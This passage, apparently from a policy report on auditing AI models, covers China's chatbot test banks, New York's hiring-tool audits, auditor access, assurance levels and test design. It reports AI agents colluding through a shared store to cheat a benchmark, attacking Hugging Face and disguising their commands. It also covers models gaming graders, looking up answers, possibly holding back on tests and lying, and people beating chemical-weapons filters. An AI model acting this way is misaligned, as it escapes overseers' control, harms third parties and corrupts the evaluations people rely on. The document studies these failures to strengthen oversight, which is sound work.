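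The standard behind China's filings covers image generators as well as chatbots. The first full version was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

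The provider writes three question banks, draws a random sample from each and grades the answers. The numbers below are minimums, except for the last row, which gives a maximum.

| Test | Size of bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | 95% refused |
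| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, so "safety" here includes a large amount of censorship. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest are commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

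The third test is the best idea in the standard, because a chatbot that refused everything would get full marks on the first two. The questions the chatbot must answer cover health, gender, occupation, and China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't avoid political trouble by having the model change the subject.

The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any filter screens it, so it is less lenient than it looks. In the terms used earlier, this is a test of the model, not the system. The standard separately requires providers to screen what users type and to employ people who monitor the service.

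The numbers are also less binding than they look. The 2025 standard makes the 90% mark a requirement in its main text, but puts the sample sizes and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". The 2024 version let a provider test its own service if three responsible people, including its legal representative, signed the report. If the service failed some requirements, the report would give the result as "partially met" and explain why. The standard doesn't require the regulator to reject such a filing.

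### How often a chatbot below the mark would pass

Random samples let some bad models through. The table treats each question as an independent draw from everything users might ask on these subjects.

| Model's true rate | Chance of passing the 1,000 hand-graded questions (90% mark) | Chance of passing the 300 questions to refuse (95% mark) |
|---|---|---|
| Two points below the mark | 3% | 10% |
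| One point below | 17% | 28% |
| At the mark | 53% | 57% |
| One point above | 88% | 85% |

A model whose answers are acceptable 89% of the time would therefore pass the hand-graded test about one time in six. It must also pass the software-graded test, and if the two samples were independent, it would pass both about 3% of the time. But the section on these tests sets no limit on attempts. With fresh samples each time, the model would have about a 25% chance of passing both tests on the same attempt at least once in ten attempts.

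Averaging the results is a bigger problem than chance. The bank needs only 20 questions on each of the seven risks to other people's rights, such as invasion of privacy and defamation, or 140 questions out of 2,000 (7%). A chatbot could fail all of them, answer everything else acceptably and score about 93%. The refusal test might not reveal these failures either, because its question bank has to cover only the risks concerning core values and discrimination.

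The provider also writes the questions and the criteria for grading the answers. The standard requires new material at least once a month and a minimum number of questions for each risk, but it can't require that the questions be hard. For example, a direct request to defame a named politician counts as a test question, though nearly any model would refuse it. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but the clause doesn't tell the provider to keep the final test questions separate, so a model may be trained on those questions and learn little else.

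### What fixed numbers gain and lose

Tests with fixed numbers take little work to run. At two minutes an answer, one person could grade the 1,600 hand-checked answers in the Chinese tests in about 53 hours, while the grid experiment described earlier needs forty volunteers for a week. New York's ratios can be calculated in a spreadsheet, though collecting reliable data on applicants is harder. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to automate the work.

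New York's law also made audits somewhat easier to compare. Gerchick and colleagues could combine the work of 11 auditors in one dataset only because the law made all of them report the same kinds of figures. China's scores are harder to compare despite their pass marks, because a score of 92% on one company's questions may reflect worse performance than 88% on another's.

Neither test would help much in checking the cyberattack clause. TC260's 2024 document urges providers to watch for models that write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it includes no test for either. A provider could add questions about attacking a power grid under the heading of national security, but the answers would show only whether the chatbot would discuss an attack, not whether it could help four criminals carry one out.

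Defenders of narrow tests can reasonably reply that such tests are enforceable. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential violations because the city's rule states what an audit must contain. This would have been very hard under a law that asked for "appropriate testing". Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but credit it with making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this reduced discrimination, since human recruiters are also biased and are not audited.

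Legislators can also tighten a narrow test later, but so far they mostly haven't. When China turned the 2024 document into a national standard, it kept all the bank sizes and pass marks in the table above. New York still uses its 2023 formula, although researchers have published detailed lists of ways to fix it.

The most useful change to New York's law would be to define coverage by what a tool does, as Wright and colleagues propose. Any software that ranks or scores applicants would then need an audit, however much weight the employer gives it. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register the audit with the city before using the tool. With both changes, using such a tool without a registered audit would be a clear violation.

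Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would stop employers from using the worst tools, but the rule would also need a minimum group size. If a perfectly fair tool advances half of all applicants and an auditor compares two groups of 20, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 500 people in each group, this would almost never happen.

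China could fix the averaging problem by setting a pass mark for each risk as well as for the whole test, with larger samples for rarer risks. It could also have the regulator write some of the questions and keep them secret until the test. The cyberattack clause needs the same precaution, because a developer that chooses the tasks can keep its model within the limit of 26 solved out of 300 by choosing harder ones.

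## What the auditor must be allowed to see and do

An auditor who writes hard tasks and keeps them secret can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer offers only the finished product for testing. Suppose the auditor sets the 300 flaw-finding tasks from the cyberattack clause and the product solves 20, which is within the limit of 26. If a filter blocked 200 of the tasks, the score is little evidence of the model's skill, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter and get much more help than the auditor did. To test the model's skill, the auditor needs a version without the filter, which only the developer can supply.

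### Ten kinds of access

Access to a model comes in three rough grades. With *black-box* access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, and *white-box* access lets the auditor see everything inside the model and often change it. These grades don't cover access to the developer's records and staff, which can matter just as much. The table applies ten kinds of access to the cyberattack clause.

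| Access | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Can people with the criminals' level of skill get useful help from what customers buy? |
| Output probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next word) | Did the model nearly find the answer, or was it far off? |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working on a problem) | Did the model lack the skill, misread the task or hold back? |
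| A version without safeguards | Can the model find flaws in grid equipment at all? |
| Fine-tuning | How much more skill could a thief or a customer train into it? |
| Weights and activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) | Are there internal signs that an answer is a lie? |
| Training data | Had the model already seen the test answers? |
| Logs | Did the developer run the tests it reports, and has the model attacked anything during internal use? |
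| Documents | What did the developer promise, and who approved the release? |
| Staff | Do people follow the written rules in practice? |

No row can replace the others. An auditor with full access to the weights still can't tell whether the company ran the tests it promised, and interviews alone won't establish whether the model can find a flaw. A compliance auditor might do good work with only the last three rows. Auditors should read reasoning traces with some caution, because a model can reach an answer by steps it doesn't write down.

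*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information available to internal auditors into structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (internal reports), operational (incident records and interviews) and technical (logs, code and model tests). It finds that technical information supports better audits but carries the greatest security risk. Developers resist technical access because of that risk, so it matters how much the access helps an auditor.

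### How much it helps to see inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Cen and Alur (2024) call black-box access a necessary minimum, which is compatible with that view.

A 2025 experiment supported the case for deeper access. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment didn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, and the teams may have differed in skill.

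In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the benefit more systematically. For each of three audit tasks, they trained *probes*, small neural networks that do the auditor's job, and varied three resources: how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small models with known gaps. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

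A gap in selection rates between groups is a property of a tool's outputs, so an auditor who can submit enough applications can measure it without looking inside the tool. Suppose a hiring tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women. With 50 applications from each group, the auditor can measure the ten-point gap only to within about 19 points either way. With 5,000 from each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

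The second task was to catch a cheating developer. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar input that the model classified the opposite way. This is like a company answering a question about a rejected applicant with the tool's result for an accepted one.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries they had, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. Adding the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added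 0.05. The average was still only about 0.69, so even an auditor who sees every layer would often be fooled.

A better defence against this kind of cheating is to let the auditor run the model on a machine the developer doesn't control during the test. The developer then has far less opportunity to swap the answers or substitute a weaker model for the one it sells.

The third task used four open language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each had to say whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to detect the lies. Giving the probe access to one internal layer, the one nearest the output, raised its AUROC by about 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). A probe with the layer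 and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. If a probe's scores follow bell curves and it wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, it catches about 95% of lies at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 15% at 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes did no better than chance on two of the models.

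Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest this may be because the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for a model that hides its hacking skill has no labelled examples of that lie to train on, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

The study proposes that auditors and companies could bargain, with the company offering more queries or computing power when it won't give access to the model's internals. This trade would be good for both sides when the auditor is measuring the fairness gap, but poor when the auditor suspects cheating and the company refuses all internal access. The evidence for frontier models is still limited, because the first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and the same resources might achieve more with a better probe.

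For the cyberattack clause, the auditor mainly needs to find out how many of the 300 tasks the model can solve. Plenty of computing power and a version of the model without safeguards would probably help more with this than seeing the activations. Internal access becomes important if the auditor suspects that the model is solving fewer tasks than it could.

### Four levels of assurance

A drafter also needs a way to specify how thorough the whole audit should be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each with its own access and duration, and give their own rough estimates of the costs. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

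| Level | Duration | Main access | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; output probabilities; reasoning traces; some documents | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of computing power; safety documents; interviews across the company | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
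| 3. High | Several years | The internals of every model; training data; continuous monitoring; any record or employee | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of chips; surprise visits | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

A level describes how confident the auditor can be, not how safe the company is. A level 1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and can report only that a few weeks of testing found no obvious problem. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers get. This can expose careless work or cherry-picked results, but the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Level 3 is meant to catch most concealment. Level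 4 would be good enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to move up to level 2 soon. A leading company might be, for example, one that within the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best. In January 2026, they judged level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

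The recommendation is sensible, but the recommended levels are weak against a company that tries to mislead its auditor. A company with billions of dollars at stake in a release has a strong motive to try. A law can't fix this by requiring level 3 today if nobody knows how to deliver it. It can require level 2 now, penalize lying to the auditor, and let a regulator raise the level later.

The higher levels also cover more than one model. An auditor who examines only a company's flagship product might correctly find it well protected but miss that staff use a more capable research model with no filters. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". To avoid it, the auditor needs a full list of the company's models and a way to check it, such as comparing it with records of how the company used its computing power.

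### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 is the best recent test of what outsiders can learn from limited access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the investigators' own report. Two of them worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They made three two-day visits to OpenAI's offices.

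OpenAI had run its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The investigators found that about 1,200 copies of the models, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged messages through a shared software store. The copies sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat, and about 700 of the copies joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

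That conclusion depended on reasoning traces. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, each containing the model's actions and reasoning. Server logs could have shown the break-in, but probably not why the models joined it, or that they recognised it as outside their task.

More access also changed the findings. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The name "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the investigators first took it to mean a stage of the models' project. After the third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set of transcripts, and they realised that PHASEONE was a single agent that had organised much of the work.

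The investigators then checked whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript in which a model had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that the transcripts covered the models behind well over 95% of the activity. Any auditor with two overlapping sets of records can use this method, which is much better than asking the company whether it has handed over everything.

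The investigation's scope was also severely limited. It covered seven agreed questions about which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The two sides agreed to exclude everything else, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the planned fixes.

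The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI for those subjects. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company investigated the incident itself and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company learned of the breach a week after it happened because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. These admissions are fairly credible because they are damaging to OpenAI. But METR's team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

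The investigators also couldn't query the main model behind the attack, an unreleased research prototype. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out experiments on how the model would behave in other circumstances. A law could require a company to preserve such a model and let investigators run it in a sealed environment.

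Computing power was a further constraint. If a typical transcript ran to two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to read all 1,300. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of free credits, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an entire level 1 audit to cost. By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators use the model up to ten times as fast as on the first.

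Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators caught it making errors and describing the attackers too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. An auditor should be able to use a different company's model, but OpenAI would then have to let a rival's software read its models' private reasoning.

The records were slightly unreliable because, in roughly 7% of the transcripts, a model had disguised its actions by making one command look like another. All the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot. Even so, a right to inspect logs is less useful if the model under investigation can alter them.

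OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed some details of how the prototype was trained and used, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting future investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

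This admission is a good argument for giving auditors a legal right of access, since an investigator who is there by invitation has to consider whether they will be invited back. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wants companies to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, or legislators to require it after serious incidents. Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the investigators in when no law required it to, and for twice inviting them back to fill gaps they had pointed out.

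### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers have reasons to be careful about what access they give auditors. If a rival or a hostile government stole the weights, it would have a finished model without its safeguards. Training data and customer logs contain personal information that privacy law may forbid the company to share. Even ordinary queries carry some risk because people can use them to extract training data or train a copy of the model, as Goyal and colleagues point out.

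Commercial secrets are harder to separate from safety information. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said that information the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. Details of the prototype's training, for example, might help explain why it attacked Hugging Face, but they would also be valuable to competitors.

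The simplest way to protect the information is to keep it on the company's premises. Auditors read documents in a locked room or on a company laptop that records what they do, and take nothing away. Companies considering a merger already use a "clean team", a few people who may see the other side's secrets but may not take part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Audit firms could do the same, with one person examining the training methods and the rest of the team seeing only that person's conclusions. Non-disclosure agreements and liability for leaks add a legal deterrent.

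Some precautions weaken the audit, such as having laboratory staff observe the evaluators at work, which Reuters reports is under discussion. Brundage and colleagues want a test environment that prevents the company from watching or influencing the tests, because a company that sees the questions can train its next model on them. A workable compromise would let the company inspect what the evaluators take out of the test environment but not watch the tests.

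The laboratories also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but there are few qualified evaluators, and those who see only one company can't compare its practices with those of other companies.

The companies have promised more access than they have so far granted. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in pledging to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access.

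Secure enclaves may eventually reduce how much developers and auditors need to trust each other. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a chip that runs a program while keeping its data hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer could load its model's weights into the enclave, the auditor could load its secret questions, and each would see only the agreed results. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tested this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the tests so far have involved only small systems that no customer uses.

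Cryptography could help prove that the audited model is the one on sale. A program can calculate a short fingerprint from all of a model's weights, and changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. The auditor would record the fingerprint during the test and compare it with that of the model running in the data centre. The developer's computers could report a false fingerprint, so the chip would have to sign a statement about what it is running, a technique called hardware attestation. Matching fingerprints wouldn't prove that the filters were unchanged unless the check covered them too.

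Similar tools could make logs tamper-evident, which would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack. But full verification of this kind belongs to assurance level 4, which doesn't yet exist. A drafter in 2026 should rely on locked rooms and contracts, and fund trials of these verification tools.

### Access under the FRONTIER Act and the EU Code

The FRONTIER Act already contains much of what an auditor would want. The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large developer to give its compliance auditor timely access to all materials, records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. An IVO, which judges whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, has a similar right of access.

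The bill's secrecy rules differ for IVOs and compliance auditors. Security rules for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. The clause on compliance auditors lacks both safeguards. It lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and insist on review at the developer's own offices. A developer could give its compliance auditor 10,000 pages in a reading room and forbid any notes. The bill should apply the "narrowly tailored" test to both.

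The phrase "reasonably necessary" will also cause arguments. The access clauses don't mention fine-tuning, weights or model versions without safeguards. The word "systems" probably covers all of them, but a developer could argue that an auditor judging its written framework doesn't need to retrain its model. The clauses also don't specify how much computing power or how many queries the auditor gets.

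The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about models. After release, signatories are supposed to give outside evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including the reasoning traces of both where they exist. Signatories may provide access through remote queries, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, and they may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. Models that qualify as "similarly safe" are exempt. The Code's provisions for outside evaluators mainly cover model testing, so the American bill is stronger on access to records and staff.

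A drafter could combine the two, with a general right to whatever is reasonably necessary and a list of things that always count. For the cyberattack clause, the list might be:

- the finished product, and the same model without filters or refusal training;
- enough computing power to make as many attempts at each task as the developer's own testers made;
- reasoning traces for every attempt, and the logs of the developer's own cyber tests;
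- private interviews with the staff who ran those tests;
- fine-tuning and access to activations, if the auditor gives written reasons to suspect that the model is holding back.

The last item makes the most sensitive access conditional, which should make the list easier for developers to accept. The clause also needs a rule for refusals. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing one from financial auditing, where the auditor draws an adverse inference if a company withholds something without adequate justification. A developer that refused to provide the version without safeguards would then have to proceed as if its model had solved more than 26 tasks.

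## Designing and running the tests

Once auditors have the right access, they have to decide what to ask the model to do. Testers have five main methods and usually start with the cheapest, because a model that can't answer questions about grid equipment, for example, is unlikely to be able to break into it. The times and costs in the table are rough estimates for testing one model for one risk, such as cyber offence.

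| Method | What it measures | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | What the model knows | Hours | Under $1,000 to run, $100,000 or more to write |
| Agent tasks in a simulated environment | What the model can do alone, with tools | Days to weeks | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Expert red teaming | What specialists can get out of the model, including things nobody planned to test | Weeks | $100,000 to $1 million |
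| Controlled trials | How much the model helps people | Months | $100,000 to several million dollars |
| Attacks on safeguards | How hard it is to get past the protections | Weeks | $50,000 to $1 million |

### What each method can miss

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. But explaining why an experiment failed is easier than making it work, so a question set can overstate how much a model would help in a laboratory.

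In an agent task, the model runs commands inside a simulated computer network. The UK AI Security Institute built one that imitates an industrial control system, so it closely matches the attack on the power grid. The simulated attack takes seven steps, and the best models released up to February 2026 completed between one and two of them on average. The usual problem with agent tasks is faulty equipment, because a tool that crashes halfway through an attempt can produce the same score as a model that lacks the skill.

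Red teamers can follow up anything odd they notice. OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red teaming on GPT-5 in 2025, with partners including the American and British government testers. At $150 an hour, that would cost $750,000. The results depend heavily on who the red teamers are, because they may miss whatever they don't think to try. After its models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the exercise was real.

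A controlled trial is the only method that directly measures how much a model helps people. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Trials are slow, however, so the tested models are often out of date by the time the results appear. It can also be hard to find a fair comparison group. In METR's follow-up, many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where AI would have helped most.

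Testers often stop attacking safeguards too soon. In early 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to defeat filters that blocked questions about chemical weapons. Within a week, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels. Earlier, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a trick that worked on every question, though they faced a stricter version of the filters that also refused many harmless requests.

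### Drawing out the model's full ability

Scores depend on the testers' effort as well as the model's ability. *Elicitation* is the effort put into drawing out that ability, and it takes four main forms. Testers can give the model better tools, such as software that lets it run code, keep notes and check its own work. They can allow more attempts at each task, or a larger token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt). They can also fine-tune the model on examples of the skill, which tends to make it refuse less often as well.

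These choices can greatly change a score. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at high-school level, researchers had published scores of 29% and 72% before Palisade Research reached 95% in late 2024 with better prompts and tools and repeated attempts. Newer models account for part of that rise. The UK AI Security Institute isolated the effect of the token budget in tests on its simulated networks. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

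Fine-tuning matters most when attackers can get the weights. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable than o3 in those areas. A test of the unmodified model would have given little evidence of how dangerous a determined group could make it.

An instruction to "test the model thoroughly" therefore means very little. The European Commission's Code of Practice is more helpful because it requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario and the tools that customers are likely to use with the model. For the cyberattack clause, testers need the hacking software that four criminals who can program could find or write. They don't need to fine-tune the model unless the developer publishes the weights or offers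 fine-tuning to customers. They would need to do much more for a scenario in which a foreign intelligence service steals the weights.

The specification should also set a minimum testing budget, based on what attackers could spend. Suppose an attempt uses 20 million tokens at $3 per million, or $60, and criminals will spend $3,000 attacking one piece of grid equipment. They can afford 50 attempts. If the model finds a usable flaw in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the criminals have a 39% chance of finding one. A tester who makes only five attempts at each task will see a success rate of about 5%, which is below the capability threshold of 19%, and will pass the model.

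Criminals can direct all their attempts at one target, but testers must make as many attempts at each of 300 tasks to match them. Fifty attempts at each task cost $900,000. Without a legal minimum number of attempts, a developer can run fewer, saving most of that money and getting a more favorable result.

The last decision is when to stop. Engineers can nearly always improve the tools a little more, so without a rule, testing could continue indefinitely or end whenever the developer likes the score. One workable rule is for the engineers to work on separate practice tasks for a minimum period, and stop once another week of work barely raises the practice score. They then freeze the tools and run the real tasks once.

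### Validity and contamination

Appendix 3 of the Code, which governs the full assessment before release, requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects the model's performance and not a fault in the test. For example, a model that can solve 10% of flaw-finding tasks would solve about 30 of the 300 and exceed the limit of 26. But if 40 tasks are broken, it would solve about 26 of the remaining 260 and pass.

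The Code accordingly calls for enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. In a safety test, it is more important to examine a model's failures than to follow the usual practice of checking its successes for signs of cheating, because spurious failures can make a dangerous model appear safe.

Cheating is still common. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found two kinds in its own test records. In *solution contamination*, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. For example, some models looked up walkthroughs of hacking exercises online. In *grader gaming*, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. For example, some models crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the flaw the exercise was about.

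The crashed servers show how much a test's results depend on its definition of success. Crashing the server is cheating in an exercise about one particular flaw, but crashing the control equipment may be the goal of an attack meant to black out a city. For the cyberattack clause, the scorer should count any method that would work on a real grid, including methods the task's author hadn't thought of.

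CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and a general category for anything new. METR had used a similar method on GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits AI review of the model's reasoning with catching many cases of cheating and helping to establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Such a checklist adds little work to any audit, but it depends on honest answers.

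Contamination can also happen in training, if the model learned from text that included the answers. Leaks usually raise scores, but in tests for dangerous capabilities a higher score counts against the developer. The more worrying leak is therefore one that lets a developer train the model to refuse or fail those particular tasks. NIST suggests that benchmark authors share solutions only on request, or make them harder for automated programs to collect. A government can also keep custody of the test material. In 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that runs models on data their developers have never seen, although its first three tasks concern image analysis, not weapons or hacking.

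The undefended replica and the one-week limit both reduce external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect it and to choose their own metrics, because a developer could choose ones that have little to do with the danger. CSET noted in 2025 that even where companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities, the tests appeared to lack validity.

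A test is reproducible if another team with the same model, tools and settings would get about the same result. This is harder to achieve for agents than for question sets, because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A comment from Princeton University researchers (2026) on the government's draft testing guidance is mainly about this problem of agent reliability.

### What the official guidance requires

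Appendix 3 also covers resources, which most laws don't cover. The people who run the tests need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used test, and three years of work in the field. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The computing budget has to allow for long runs, parallel runs, and repeats.

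Parallel runs matter when tasks are long. In the four Anthropic incidents, each attempt at a hacking exercise took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. At 20 hours each, 50 attempts at each of 300 tasks would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years if the testers ran them one after another. With 1,000 copies of the model running at once, the same attempts would take less than two weeks.

Twenty business days is reasonable for agent tasks when the tools already exist, but far too short for a controlled trial that has to recruit and train volunteers. The appendix gives almost no other numbers. Instead, the Code mostly relies on terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art", and defines the latter as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. These terms won't go out of date, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer had met them.

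The American guidance is more practical but narrower, and it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft explains how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* describes the draft's advice on comparing models fairly, controlling costs, preventing cheating and deciding whether a model may use the internet. NIST's *New Report* announced a companion document on the statistics.

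NAAIMES (2026), the guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, also covers automated tests. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and how to build a test or interpret the results. It leaves agent tests mostly to other documents because they raise extra questions about reliability, tools and the sealed environment. Official advice is therefore most detailed for the cheapest methods, while the cyberattack clause depends mainly on the expensive ones. A drafter can't rely on the phrase "in accordance with NIST guidance" alone to specify the tests.

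### Models are outgrowing the tests

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest measurements. METR expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

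The same update found that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One reason, according to METR (2026), is that models had outgrown the earlier tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that there were few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long they would take a person.

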